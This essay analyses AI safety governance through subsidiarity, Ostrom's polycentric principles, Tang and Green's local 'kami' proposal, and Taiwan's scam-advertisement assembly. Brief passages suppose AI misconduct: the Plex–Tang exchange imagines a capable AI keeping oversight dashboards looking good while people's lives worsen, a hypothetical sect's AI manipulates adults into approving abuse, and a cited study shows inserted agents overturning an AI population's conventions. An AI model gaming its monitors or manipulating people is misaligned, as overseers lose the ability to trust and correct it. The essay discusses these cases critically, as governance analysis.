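# Decentralised and Centralised Governance of AI Safety: Can Local Rules Scale Up Through Subsidiarity?

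## What it means to govern AI safety locally or centrally

Governing AI safety means using rules, tests, checks and penalties to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing harm. Many bodies already do some of this, including the companies that train AI models, the hospitals, schools and firms that use them, professional associations, courts, national governments and international organisations. People disagree about how to divide the work. Some want a strong central authority, because a dangerous system can hurt people far from whoever built it. Others want communities, companies and professions to set rules for the systems they use, with sectors, states and international bodies taking over only what those groups cannot handle. This second proposal is based on subsidiarity, the principle that a decision belongs to the lowest level able to make it well. Subsidiarity is much older than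 AI, and most of the arguments for and against it predate its application to software.

### Five functions, several levels

The terms "centralised" and "decentralised" describe single functions of governance better than whole systems. Governing a hazardous technology involves at least five functions: making the rules, testing the product, monitoring its use, enforcing the rules, and repairing any harm. Some of these can be centralised while others are decentralised.

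In a hypothetical hospital, the emergency department uses a triage assistant, a program that reads the notes on arriving patients and suggests whom the doctors should see first. A software vendor built the assistant on a base model, a general AI model that a large company trains and many other products use. Each function has one version that the hospital can carry out and another that only someone higher up can.

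| Function | What the hospital can do | What a higher level can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Making rules | Require a nurse to confirm every "can wait" rating | Set duties for all hospitals, or for all companies that sell base models |
| Testing | Run the assistant on last year's patients | Probe the base model for faults that no hospital would think to look for |
| Monitoring | Notice on the ward that the assistant underrates chest pain in older women | Compare reports from hundreds of hospitals |
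| Enforcing | Retrain staff, or switch the assistant off | Fine the vendor, or take the product off the market |
| Repairing harm | Treat the injured patient and explain what happened | Award damages, or correct the base model for every customer |

The best place differs from row to row, and sometimes within a row. A nurse may spot a gross error within one shift, long before any national agency hears of it. A fault that misleads the assistant once in fifty thousand cases will look like bad luck in any single hospital, and only someone who pools the reports can see it. Repair is also divided, because the hospital can look after the patient but cannot change the model. This hospital might therefore have local rules, shared monitoring and central repair, and a single label such as "centralised" would describe that arrangement poorly.

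A local body can also have formal authority over a decision without controlling much of what determines its effect. Suppose the hospital has every legal right to decide how the assistant behaves, but the model company updates the base model overnight. The product the hospital tested last month is no longer the one it is using.

Two levels can also share a function, in which case the central rule can be a floor, which lower levels may exceed, a ceiling, which they may not, or both. Say a national law requires a clinician to review each triage rating within thirty minutes. If the law is only a floor, the hospital may insist on ten minutes. If it is also a ceiling, it preempts (displaces) the hospital's stricter rule. A ceiling lets a vendor sell one product across the whole country, but it also stops a hospital from being more careful when it has good reason to be. Two people who both favour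 national rules for AI may therefore want nearly opposite things, one to guarantee a minimum and the other to prevent stricter local rules.

### Subsidiarity, from a papal letter to a treaty

Pope Pius XI gave the classic statement of subsidiarity in *Quadragesimo Anno* (1931), an encyclical, or formal papal letter. He thought that individualism had destroyed the associations that once stood between the person and the state, and that the state had taken on all their burdens and was overwhelmed. He wrote that it was an injustice to give a higher body "what lesser and subordinate organizations can do".

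Pius did not want a weak state, though that passage sounds like a plea for one when read alone. He reserved for the state the tasks that only it can do, which he named as "directing, watching, urging, restraining". These would include much of what the table lists under monitoring and enforcing. He expected the state to do its own work more powerfully once it was rid of lesser business. He also granted that changed conditions had moved many tasks from small associations to large ones, so the right level for a task can shift over time. And he denied that free competition could direct economic life by itself.

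European lawyers later turned the idea into a test, set out in Article 5(3) of the Treaty on European Union. Outside its areas of exclusive authority, the Union may act only if the member states cannot sufficiently achieve the objective, whether at central, regional or local level, and if the Union can achieve it better "by reason of the scale or effects of the proposed action". Both conditions must hold, so a task stays with the states if they do it well enough or if the Union would do it no better. Under a protocol to the treaty, each national parliament has eight weeks to send a reasoned objection to a draft law that it thinks fails the test.

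For the triage assistant, a central rule about which nurse confirms a rating fails the first part of the test, because hospitals can settle that well enough themselves. Central testing of the base model for hidden faults plausibly passes both parts, because few hospitals have the staff for it and a faulty model reaches patients in every country where someone has built on it. Article 5 also requires proportionality, which means the Union may do no more than its objectives require. So even when a task rightly moves to the central level, proportionality favours a floor over a heavier rule wherever a floor would be enough.

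The weakness of this test is that its result depends on how one describes the objective. A hospital can achieve safe triage within its own walls, but if the aim is the same standard of safety in every European hospital, only a European body can achieve it, more or less by definition. For this or a similar reason, *Legitimate objectives in the principle of subsidiarity under Art. 5(3) TEU* proposes checking that the chosen objective is legitimate before applying the two parts of the test. Da Silva (2023), in *Subsidiarity and the Allocation of Governmental Powers*, goes further and concludes that subsidiarity as such is "not a useful allocative principle", since it gives no guidance on many questions about who should hold which power. That seems slightly too harsh, because subsidiarity does settle who has to make the case for moving a power, though not what would count as making that case.

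The Catholic Church has since applied its principle of subsidiarity to AI. An earlier Vatican document, *Antiqua et Nova*, invoked the principle in AI governance and called for spreading regulatory decisions across several levels of society, according to *Magnifica Humanitas*, Catholic Outlook's commentary on the later encyclical of the same name. In the encyclical, Leo XIV (2026) includes subsidiarity among the principles of Catholic social teaching, alongside solidarity and the common good, and devotes a later chapter to AI that covers responsibility, transparency and governance. Pairing subsidiarity with solidarity implies that a group that handles its own affairs still owes something to people outside it.

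### Two grounds, and where they conflict

Andreas Føllesdal of the University of Oslo is the philosopher who has worked longest on why the lower level should be preferred. Føllesdal (1998), in *Survey Article*, defined subsidiarity as leaving powers with the lower units unless a central unit would be more efficient or effective. Føllesdal (2025), in *Subsidiarity*, calls it a "rebuttable presumption for the local", which puts the burden of argument on whoever wants to centralise. His recent book lists six possible justifications for this presumption. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, draws two justifications from Føllesdal's work to examine whether a superintelligent AI could ever legitimately govern people. These two are enough to show the difficulty.

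One argument for local governance is that it produces better results. Føllesdal's entry on federalism in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the usual reasons: local decision-makers know local needs, a centre that decides everything becomes overloaded, and units that try different solutions can learn from one another. Better results can also justify giving a power to a higher level. The entry quotes the economist Tommaso Padoa-Schioppa, who accepted only "indivisibilities, economies of scale, externalities, and strategic requirements" as efficiency arguments for doing so. These cover tasks that cannot be divided, are cheaper in bulk, affect outsiders, or require a group to act as one. Testing a base model is a clear example of economies of scale, because one good laboratory can run the tests once so that a thousand hospitals don't each have to run them, probably badly.

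The other reason is self-government. On this view, it is good in itself for people to decide the matters that mainly affect them, even when someone else would decide slightly better.

The two grounds are separate, though they often support the same choice. Suppose the people of the hospital's town, after an open debate, choose a triage setting that shortens waiting times but misses a few more heart attacks than the national setting would. If success is measured by fewer missed heart attacks, the first ground supports the national setting, while the second supports the town's. More data will not settle the disagreement, because both sides already accept the numbers.

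*Subsidiarity and International Human-Rights Courts* (Føllesdal, 2016) examines the European Court of Human Rights, which allows states a "margin of appreciation", or some discretion in judging whether they have complied with the human rights convention they signed. In 2012 the United Kingdom proposed that the Court should override a national court only where that court had "clearly erred". Opponents of such deference argued that where national procedures are known to fail minorities, any margin breaches the Court's duty. The states agreed to write subsidiarity and the margin into the convention's preamble. Here too, the functions are divided between levels, with states applying the convention first and the Court keeping the final say on what it means.

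Føllesdal argues that states should get a margin on certain rights, under conditions, and that central power is justified only as far as it serves individuals better than the states would alone. His book builds on this to distinguish versions of subsidiarity that protect the local unit's immunity, whatever it does, from versions that make local authority depend on whether it promotes the interests of the people who live under it. He finds the second kind easier to defend, partly because the first lacks any "quality control" over how local authorities treat people inside or outside their borders. He concedes, however, that the second kind gives subsidiarity weaker support.

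That concession matters for bottom-up AI governance. If the hospital's authority over its assistant rests on the interests of its patients, the hospital keeps that authority only as long as its rules serve them. A company has an even weaker claim, because although it may be the lowest level at which anyone can change a base model, most of the people who live with the model's failures had no say in the company's rules. "Local" can mean close to the technology or close to the people affected. These can be quite different bodies, and the argument from self-government supports local authority only in the second sense.

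Rost takes the conflict to its limit by imagining an AI more capable than any human institution at every task. Judging by results alone would then favour transferring one power after another to the AI, and the pressure to widen its mandate would never stop. Only the argument for self-government counts against this. Even without such an AI, anyone who defends local rules purely by their results has to give them up once central rules work better.

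### Polycentric governance and nested enterprises

Subsidiarity divides authority among levels, from local to central. Polycentric governance is looser, with several centres of authority that are partly independent and partly overlapping, and none in charge of everything. The imagined hospital might answer at once to a health ministry, a regulator of medical devices, an insurer, the doctors' professional body and, through its terms of use, the model company. None of these contains the others. Rost borrows a distinction from the political scientists Liesbet Hooghe and Gary Marks: some systems stack general-purpose governments in a few levels, such as town, province and state, while others consist of single-task bodies whose territories overlap. AI governance can easily involve both.

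The idea owes much of its standing to the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. She drew eight design principles from the cases that lasted, and Garrido-Merchán (2026) restates them for AI in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*. The first seven concern a single group: clear boundaries, rules that fit local conditions, a say for those affected, monitors who answer to the users, penalties that start small, cheap ways to settle disputes, and outside authorities who respect the group's right to organise. The eighth, nested enterprises, applies when a resource belongs to a larger system. In that case, Garrido-Merchán writes, "appropriation, provision, monitoring, enforcement, conflict resolution, and governance are organized in multiple nested layers". Appropriation means taking from the resource, and provision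 means contributing to its upkeep.

Ostrom's eighth principle lists several functions and assigns each of them to more than one layer. Under this model, monitoring happens on the ward, in the hospital and across the sector, and the upper layers monitor without waiting for the lower ones to fail. The upper layers therefore have more to do than a quick reading of subsidiarity would suggest.

Her principles need care when applied to AI safety. Garrido-Merchán applies them to data, computing power, models, knowledge and energy, all of which people can hold and maintain in common. Safety is different. Farmers who overdraw a shared canal run short of water themselves, whereas a company that releases a faulty base model may leave most of the damage to strangers, so it may lack the motive that holds an irrigation group together.

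Devolution, in which a centre lends out powers that it can take back, differs from both subsidiarity and polycentric governance. Da Silva and Weinstock, in *Subsidiarity as a Normative Political Concept*, define subsidiarity in terms of final authority, which means in part that no other body can substitute its own decision. A hospital that sets its own rules only until a ministry decides otherwise lacks that authority. David Hume's model commonwealth of 1752 gave its local units several powers but let the centre always overrule their laws and court judgments, so the Stanford entry does not class it as federal. A body that looks local can also be an arm of the centre. Pius XI saw this danger in the official syndicates of his day, a system in which the state licensed one body for each trade. He reported that some people feared the state was "substituting itself for free activity".

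Both ideas still require rules. Garrido-Merchán cites the ecologist Garrett Hardin, who argued in 1968 that herders who share a pasture will ruin it, since each gains the whole benefit of an extra animal and bears only part of the damage from overgrazing. Hardin's pasture was open to everyone and had no rules, whereas Ostrom's cases had members, limits and penalties, and many of them lasted for centuries. Subsidiarity obliges a higher level to act when the lower ones cannot achieve an end on their own, as an essay at E-International Relations explains, so it does not justify keeping every authority away from AI.

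Defenders of bottom-up AI safety still have two questions to answer. The first is whether local rules add up to safety at a larger scale. A thousand hospitals can each have sensible rules and still miss a fault that none of them can see, or shift a risk on to people whom none of them treats. The second is whether many separate systems are more robust than one. Variety limits the damage from a bad rule or a bad model only as far as the systems differ, and hospitals with different rules may all be running the same base model.

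## How a local group sets safety rules for an AI system

To set a safety rule for an AI system, a local group must settle who takes part and what they decide. The decision then has to change what the system does, and the group needs a way to notice when the rule fails and revise it. The most detailed proposal for doing this comes from Audrey Tang, Taiwan's digital minister until 2024 and now its cyber ambassador, and Caroline Green of the University of Oxford. Tang's main evidence is Taiwan's response to AI-generated scam advertisements.

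### A local steward with an off switch

Tang and Green call their framework the 6-Pack of Care. Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI presents it in *Civic AI* as an addition to existing work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Five of the six packs adapt the political theorist Joan Tronto's account of care: noticing needs, taking responsibility, acting competently, responding to the people affected, and building solidarity. Tang and Green added the sixth, symbiosis, to stop useful local systems from growing into a new central power.

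Tang and Green model such a system on the kami, which in Shinto is the spirit of one place, such as a river or a grove. An AI kami would serve one place or purpose, and the community would own it, inspect it and switch it off. Nothing inherent in an AI system keeps it small, so its builders have to add limits. On the project's website, Civic AI, Tang and Green list caps on computing power and reach, an expiry date, and a ban on widening the system's scope without new authorisation and local consent. Tang gives small models for Taiwanese, Hakka and Indigenous languages as examples of AI kami.

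Tang describes a kami that runs on an ordinary laptop. Its memory is stored locally, and its owners can replace its language model. This would solve one of the problems at the hospital whose triage assistant changed overnight, because a model company cannot update a copy on someone else's machine. The community would still inherit any faults already in that copy.

Tang and Green illustrate the rule-making with an imagined city whose "flood-bot" decides relief claims after a flood. Before launch, the city publishes an engagement contract, ideally one page long, which names the bot's purpose, the person responsible for it, the people who can pause it and the compensation for errors. A citizens' assembly proposes terms, and officials must either adopt each proposal or publish their reasons for refusing. The assembly endorses several proofs of residence. Officials accept utility bills, employers'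 letters and neighbours' statements, but refuse bank statements because some people could not supply them.

All this belongs to what Tang and Green call the slow lane, where people set the limits, the rights that nobody may trade away and the conditions for a pause. They want this lane to be slow because the limits should last. In the fast lane, the bot handles individual claims at machine speed, with no new deliberation as long as it stays within the limits. Similarly, the assembly sets the terms for model updates but does not vote on each one. Tang and Green compare this to a democracy with a slow constitution, faster legislation and still faster executive action.

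The flood-bot's contract requires that the bot be paused if the denial rate passes 25% in any district, and that any rule be withdrawn if it draws appeals in more than 20% of cases. One night the denial rate in one district reaches 31%. The oversight board pauses the bot, withdraws a rule about proof of residence and compensates the people the bot wrongly refused. After six weeks the bot transfers its records to the housing office and shuts down.

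A trigger like this can miss a small group. Suppose the bot normally denies 10% of claims, and 5% of a district's claimants speak a language that it misreads. If it denies all their claims, the district's denial rate rises only to 14.5%, well short of the trigger. Tang and Green partly close this gap by letting affected people write their own tests. In their example, speakers of one language notice mistranslated rules and submit a translation test, which the bot fails. Staff then send uncertain translations to bilingual reviewers, and any future model must pass the same test before release. Someone still has to notice the pattern first, which is hard when each claimant sees only their own refusal.

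The flood-bot is fictional, and Tang's working example is much more modest. Tang and a collaborator, Tenzin Yangtso, keep a kami on a small computer and feed it their writing and arguments. Tang used it on a flight without internet. This shows that two people can hold and run such a system themselves, but the pause triggers, appeals and compensation funds remain largely untried.

### Finding rules that opposing groups accept

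The slow lane needs a method for turning many opinions into a rule. Tang prefers bridging algorithms, which favour proposals that people with opposing views rate well. Taiwan used one, a program called Polis, in its 2015 dispute over Uber. Tang explains in *⿻ Plurality & 6pack.care* that participants can agree or disagree with a fellow citizen's statement but cannot reply to it. Polis places people who vote alike near one another on a map and highlights statements that win support in more than one cluster of voters. X's Community Notes applies a similar idea to corrections of posts. A note appears only if people with differing views rate it helpful, according to Tang's AI Frontiers essay, *AI Alignment Cannot Be Top-Down* (2025).

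Suppose 100 residents vote on three rules for their town's AI helpline and fall into two groups, of 80 and 20, based on how they voted. A simple bridging score for each rule is the share of one group that agrees with it multiplied by the share of the other.

| Proposed rule | Agree, larger group (80) | Agree, smaller group (20) | Agree, all 100 | Bridging score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep no record of any conversation | 76 (95%) | 2 (10%) | 78 | 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095 |
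| Let a person confirm every refusal of benefits | 56 (70%) | 15 (75%) | 71 | 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.525 |
| Answer in the smaller group's language too | 12 (15%) | 18 (90%) | 30 | 0.15 × 0.90 = 0.135 |

A count of all votes puts the ban on records first. The bridging score puts human confirmation first, because most people in both groups can accept it. Real systems infer the groups from the votes and use more complex statistics, but the effect is similar.

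In this example, the 20 residents have as much influence on the score as the 80. Tang argues that bridging therefore helps marginalised voices, since small, coherent clusters are harder to win over and count for more. But it helps only minorities large and united enough to form a cluster. Three deaf residents who need the helpline to work by text would be absorbed into whichever cluster their other votes resemble.

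Bridging can also fail a minority that does form a cluster. The language rule matters a great deal to the smaller group but scores badly because the larger group sees no need for it. Tang and Green reply that basic rights come before bridging, and that they would settle factual questions by evidence instead of votes. This is a reasonable answer, but it means the strongest protection for minorities has to come from outside the algorithm.

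### From a written policy to a working filter

Once a group has agreed on a rule, the AI system can apply it with a classifier, a program that sorts messages into allowed and forbidden. A conventional classifier learns a fixed rule from many labelled examples, so a new rule requires new examples and more training. OpenAI released an alternative, gpt-oss-safeguard, with help from ROOST, an initiative for open online safety tools. This model takes a policy written in plain language along with a message, and judges whether the message breaks the policy. The group can change later verdicts by editing the policy, without retraining the model.

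A forum for people recovering from addiction might forbid all talk of drug doses, while an overdose-prevention charity would want to allow it. Both could run the same classifier with different policies, either on users' messages or on a chatbot's answers before anyone sees them.

If a community's policy bans "harmful advice" without further detail, the model has to interpret "harmful", which leaves much of the decision to the company that trained it. A careful group would test its draft on difficult cases that members had already judged, then rewrite the policy wherever the model's judgments differed from theirs. Even a well-written policy governs only the messages that pass through the filter, so it cannot remove a dangerous ability from the base model. Communities that use the same classifier will also share its mistakes.

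### Conventions that no one chose

AI agents that interact can also settle on rules without any person or central body setting them. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested this with a naming game that repeatedly paired 24 copies of a language model at random. In each pairing, each agent picked one of ten letters. Their scores rose if the letters matched and fell if they didn't. Each agent had a record of only its last five pairings, and the instructions did not mention that it belonged to a larger population.

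The researchers ran the game with four models. With three of them, the whole population settled on one letter by about round 15, while the oldest model, Llama 2, took longer. Populations of 200 agents also reached agreement.

The more worrying result for safety is that bias emerged from the exchanges between agents. Agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no significant preference among the ten letters in their first move, but their populations settled on some letters much more often than others. A community could therefore test every agent separately, find no bias, and still end up with a biased group.

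The researchers then added agents that always used a different letter. Once there were enough of them, the whole population switched to that letter. The number needed varied with the model and the letter, and some Llama 3.1 populations abandoned a weak convention even without these agents. Someone who could add enough such agents to a network might overturn its conventions in the same way.

Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that the models could have recognised the game from their training data and reproduced the known outcome. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) asked several models whether the instructions described one opponent or a population, and every answer was one opponent. An agent playing against one opponent should stick with the first letter that works, but if all the agents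 did so, different pairs would settle on different letters and the population would never agree.

The reply is fairly convincing on this point. But in this game any letter works as well as another, and everyone benefits from agreeing. Safety rules often require agents to give something up, and the experiment does not show that agents would converge on such a rule, or on a good one.

### Taiwan's assembly and the scam advertisements

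In early 2024, Facebook advertisements in Taiwan used AI-generated likenesses of well-known people, including Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, to sell fraudulent investments. Tang, then digital minister, wanted to stop them without censorship. On 23 March the ministry held an online assembly with a Taiwanese university and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab.

Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs reports in *"Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity" Citizens' Deliberative Assembly* that the organisers sent text messages to 200,000 random mobile numbers and received 1,760 valid replies, a response rate below 1%. From the respondents, they chose people to match the population by gender, age and region. The 447 people who took part were split into 44 groups of about ten, with 12 groups reserved for people in digital jobs. They spent an afternoon watching two short videos, discussing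 the options and questioning experts. Liu (2024), in *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*, reports that 436 of them completed surveys before and after. Tang adds that participants had to convince the nine others at their table before an idea could advance.

Tang describes an assembly about scam advertisements. Its proposals included requiring digital signatures for advertisements and making platforms liable for victims' full losses, and more than 85% of participants backed the final package. The four official questions were broader and did not mention scams. The first was whether to strengthen platforms' self-regulation or government supervision, and the others were about how platforms should use AI to protect "information integrity".

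The answers to the first question were not very decisive. After the discussion, 85.3% of participants agreed that platforms should bear the primary responsibility and 86.2% agreed that the government should, so most must have agreed with both. Heavy fines for platforms had 85.5% support. The discussion clearly changed minds on one proposal. Support for forcing platforms to disclose their algorithms fell by 27.5 points, to 55.6%.

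Tang says that the advertisements came under legal regulation two months after the assembly. But Taiwan had already passed a law in 2023 that made platforms verify anyone advertising financial products, according to a Reuters investigation that Carrier Management (2025) republished. The ministry linked the assembly's findings to an anti-fraud bill that the cabinet had recently proposed. The assembly probably strengthened a policy that was already under way, which is useful but a smaller effect than Tang's account suggests.

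In 2024, regulators extended verification to all advertisers and told Meta, which owns Facebook, that they would fine it $180,000 for each unverified scam advertisement. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed the company's profit in Taiwan, and Meta complied.

Accounts of the effect differ. In the AI Frontiers essay, Tang wrote that the scam advertisements were "gone" by 2025, but a few months later spoke of a 94% fall in advertisements that impersonate someone. The ministry gives the same 94% figure, along with a 96% fall in investment scam advertisements. The closest thing to an outside check comes from internal Meta documents that Reuters obtained. They describe Meta's own tests, in which verification cut scam advertisements by up to 29% in the places that required it.

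Meta's figure covers only the immediate effect of verification, whereas the ministry's covers a longer period in which Taiwan also scanned advertisements with its own AI system and opened a portal for public reports. A large fall seems likely, since a reporter who tried to place test scam advertisements for an article in the Taipei Times (2025) found that Meta's system would not let them run in Taiwan. But "gone" is too strong, because Taiwan fined Meta about $590,000 for four violations during 2025. Scammers also had other ways to reach people. *Taiwan's 2025 misinformation survey* (Taiwan FactCheck Center, 2026) reports that 75% of respondents had received suspicious messages about investments.

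The new rule also affected people outside the group that made it, which is called a spillover. When Meta blocked an unverified advertiser in Taiwan, its system showed the same advertisements more often to users in other countries. A Meta document from March 2025 recorded that both the revenue and the harm had moved there. Staff concluded that Meta would only be relocating the scams unless every country enforced verification. Meta spokesman Andy Stone told Reuters that verification is "not a silver bullet" and works best alongside other tools.

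Tang and Green acknowledge that the advertisements moved to nearby jurisdictions. They think the resulting pressure on those jurisdictions spreads good rules, and say that Japan is now fast-tracking similar legislation. They may be right, but good rules do not spread automatically. Reuters found that Meta had earlier deleted scam advertisements that Japanese regulators were likely to find in searches, and that Japan then did not require verification. Stone denied that the deletions were misleading, saying that they also removed the advertisements from the platform.

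### Objections to local rule-making

Taiwan is an unusual example of a local group because it has 23 million people and a government that can threaten a company with ruinous fines. It seems local only in comparison with a platform that operates worldwide. A neighbourhood association could run the same kind of assembly and reach the same conclusions, and Meta could ignore it. Tang and Green admit that they have not settled who decides what counts as "local" or who has the authority to escalate a problem. These questions could arise as soon as a flood-bot's decisions affected a downstream town that had no seat in the assembly.

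The ministry's own figures contradict Tang's description of the 447 participants as a mirror of the population by age, education, region and occupation. Only 11.7% had no college education, and nobody came from the outlying islands of Kinmen and Matsu. About 93% needed a computer or the internet for work, although the organisers had aimed for roughly 54%. The organisers weighted the results by gender, age and region, but this could not supply the missing views from Kinmen and Matsu.

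In their reply about marginalised groups, Tang and Green focus on trust. They recommend starting with small, practical agreements, such as on basic facts about local water quality, and letting people take part without revealing their identity to the state. They note that public trust in Taiwan's government rose from 9% in 2014 to over 70% by 2020. These recommendations address wariness about taking part more than a lack of time, education or equipment.

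Many communities would also struggle to provide the responsible officer, oversight board, tests and compensation money that an engagement contract needs. Verhulst and Chwalisz (2025), in *The case for local and regional public engagement in governing artificial intelligence*, argue that local bodies understand the context better and earn trust more easily, and they cite a database of 153 examples of local AI governance. They think global assemblies achieve little, since no public authority at that level can enforce the results. But they also call for programmes to train local people in AI and its governance, so they evidently don't think every community already has the capacity.

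To address cost, Tang and Green suggest attaching conditions to the money governments already spend on AI. Vendors would set aside funds for compensation, while small community projects would share insurance instead. This seems workable for a city buying a system, but it offers less to volunteers who download a free model, because they have no vendor to hold to a contract.

Tang and Green say that the mechanisms, though not the specifics, would work outside Taiwan. In California, for example, more than 1,400 state employees produced over 2,600 ideas on government efficiency in a ten-week deliberation. This is decent evidence that people elsewhere will use these tools, but little evidence that a powerful company would obey the resulting rules. Tang and Green also say that the framework still needs testing in places with weaker institutions or deeper ethnic divisions.

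The hardest case is a community whose own values are cruel. Suppose a closed sect uses an AI system to watch and punish its children, and the system keeps persuading the adults that this is right. The sect owns the system, wrote its policy and could switch it off at any time, so the arrangement passes most tests of local control. Tang and Green would rule this out with a baseline of rights that no assembly can trade away and a right to leave. But children cannot simply leave, and adults whom the system has persuaded will not want to. Both protections depend on someone outside the community who can enforce them.

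## How local rules are combined at higher levels

A decision escalates, or moves up a level, when a local group cannot settle it or when it affects people outside the group. The higher level then has to send back an answer that each local group can use. Even honest and competent groups can fail at this, because individually sensible choices may combine to produce a result that few of the groups wanted.

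### One incident, three levels

A small clinic might use an AI assistant to sort patients' messages into urgent and routine. A patient on blood thinners writes that her stools have turned black, a possible sign of internal bleeding, and the assistant files the message as routine. A nurse finds it that afternoon. The clinic immediately makes a local rule that a nurse will read every message from patients on blood thinners.

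The clinic then applies the test for escalation. It cannot remove the cause, because the vendor controls the assistant, and the fault could hurt patients at other clinics that use the same product. Either reason would be enough to send the case to the medical regulator.

Suppose 400 clinics use the assistant, each receives 5,000 messages a month, and the assistant makes this error once in 50,000 messages. A single clinic will see the error about once every ten months and may well attribute it to chance. If every clinic catches and reports its cases, the regulator will receive about 40 reports a month. It then orders the vendor to correct the fault and makes the first clinic's rule a minimum requirement for all 400.

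The vendor traces the fault to the base model. Pharmacies and insurers run products on the same model, and the medical regulator has no power over most of them, so it passes the case to a national AI authority. The authority responds in three ways. It sets a minimum requirement that the base model's provider fix the fault and tell every customer. It publishes a standard consisting of test messages for any product that handles health questions. It also advises clinics to have staff check a random sample of "routine" messages. Clinics must follow this advice or explain publicly why they don't. A clinic whose nurses already read every message could give that as its reason.

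A test that seems sensible can ruin this process. Suppose clinics have to report a fault only after it has occurred three times, to spare the regulator trivial reports. Each clinic would take about two and a half years to see three occurrences, and in that time the assistant would make about 1,200 of these errors nationwide. Clinics should therefore report every incident, even though the power to decide moves up only when a case passes the test.

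Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) recommend something similar in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework they prepared for the Australian government. When AI agents from several organisations interact in a shared environment, each organisation can watch its own agents but cannot see a harmful pattern that runs across all of them. The framework therefore calls for compulsory sharing of incident reports and monitoring that pools everyone's data.

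Escalation also requires a higher body that can take the case. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems where one organisation governs every agent, systems where several organisations accept common rules, and open environments with no central authority. The clinic has two bodies above it, but an organisation whose agent meets a stranger's agent on the open internet may have none, and would have to rely on standards that others adopt voluntarily.

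Speed is another difficulty. Reid and colleagues warn that a failure can spread through a system of agents before any human can step in, overwhelming oversight that relies on escalating problems at human speed. The clinic's immediate local rule therefore matters as much as its report. A group that needs permission to pause its own system stays exposed until the higher level answers.

### Who may escalate, and who draws the boundaries

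The imagined clinic reported its own near miss. A clinic that feared blame might have kept quiet, so it matters who else can escalate a case. If only clinics can, a patient whose clinic is at fault has no way to reach the regulator. If patients and staff can too, the regulator will hear of more faults, but also receive many complaints that a phone call to the clinic would have settled. If the regulator can take over any case it chooses, the clinics have only devolved power.

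The boundaries between groups can also change the result. Suppose nine clinics, divided equally among three districts, vote on a stricter rule, with four in favour and five against, and each district passes its majority view to a federation. If two districts contain two supporters each, two of the three districts back the rule, and the federation adopts it even though most clinics oppose it. If three of the four supporters are in one district, only that district backs the rule, and the federation rejects it.

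Tang and Green leave both questions open. The FAQ on their website, Civic AI, describes the institutions that would answer them as work still to do, and acknowledges that subsidiarity can turn into fragmentation. Leaving these questions open is a large gap in a bottom-up proposal, because whoever answers them will have a good deal of power over the groups below.

### Can local solutions be repeated upwards?

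Tang's fullest defence of combining local rules at higher levels comes from a conversation with an AI safety researcher known as Plex. In the published transcript, Plex and Tang agree that today's AI systems already steer people in harmful ways, and that the world needs better coordination before it builds much stronger ones. They disagree about whether good local arrangements can be combined into a good whole.

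Plex and Tang first disagree about measurement. Plex worries that people could lose control through many small decisions to hand judgment over to AI, none of which looks alarming on its own. Tang proposes local and regional dashboards that would show when a system's effects depart from what people want, for instance by tracking polarisation. Plex thinks dashboards would delay the problem, but that a capable enough AI could learn to keep the measurements looking good while people's lives got worse. Plex also thinks a really robust set of measures would require something like a solution to moral philosophy.

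Tang replies that moral philosophy is hard only when one tries to solve it for everybody. Tang considers it fairly easy at a "hyperlocal" scope, meaning one small community and its own concerns, and "computationally trivial compared to the universal case". Tang has a point, since a clinic can ask its patients whether they would accept slower replies in return for a nurse's attention, while nobody can ask all of humanity how to weigh speed against care. But moral questions can still be hard within a small group, such as when a family has to divide an inheritance.

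Plex accepts that the local claim may be true but argues that, even if every community solves its own moral problems, the system as a whole may not move towards anything its members would have called good. Each step can look fine locally while the whole system gradually becomes very bad. Plex compares this to a cancer that the parts of a body fail to notice.

Tang agrees that local reasoning has to extend to the next level of organisation, and calls this ordinary subsidiarity in Elinor Ostrom's style. People belong to several communities at once and already have to reconcile those communities' demands. Tang expects groups to negotiate in the same way and resolve conflicts at a slightly higher level, "but never at the very top level", so nobody would need a single answer for the whole world.

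Overlapping membership helps with some problems. A nurse at the clinic who is also a customer of the pharmacy can tell each about the other's trouble. But the fault in the sorting assistant would have stayed hidden however many groups the nurses belonged to, because only a count across hundreds of clinics could reveal it. Tang's account explains how groups might settle a conflict they know about, but it is less useful when no group can see that anything is wrong.

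Plex calls Tang's picture "not implausible" but does not see how moving up a level guards against such failures. Plex also thinks that, without agreement at the top, groups that drop the shared values would gradually outcompete the rest. In a comment after the conversation, Plex still wants to understand why Tang expects local solutions to keep working for the smallest groups as they are repeated at larger scales. Plex nevertheless considers Tang's work on coordination among the most useful approaches in the field. Neither proves the point at issue, but Plex is right that Tang needs to argue for it.

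### When honest votes do not add up

A voting puzzle called the discursive dilemma shows that combining groups' judgments can fail even when every group is honest and reasons correctly. Suppose three bodies must decide whether clinics may use the corrected assistant again. All three agree to approve it only if it is accurate enough and staff can override it in time.

| Body | Accurate enough? | Staff can override it in time? | Approve? |
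| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Federation of clinics | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nurses' association | Yes | No | No |
| Patients' council | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | No, 2 to 1 |

Each row is consistent, but the bottom row is not. The majority accepts both conditions for approval and still refuses to approve.

The result therefore depends on what the bodies vote on. If they vote on the two conditions and apply the rule to the results, they approve an assistant that two of the three consider unsafe. If they vote directly on approval, they reject it but cannot give a reason that most of them believe. This is especially awkward under a duty to adopt or explain, because most of them think the assistant is accurate and most think staff can override it in time.

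For a safety decision, a direct vote on approval seems the better default. The nurses and the patients both expect harm, though for different reasons, and wrongly approving the assistant is probably worse than delaying it. The bodies could also look for evidence before they vote. How quickly a nurse can override the assistant is largely a factual question, and a week of timed trials might change the view of the nurses' association or of the other two bodies.

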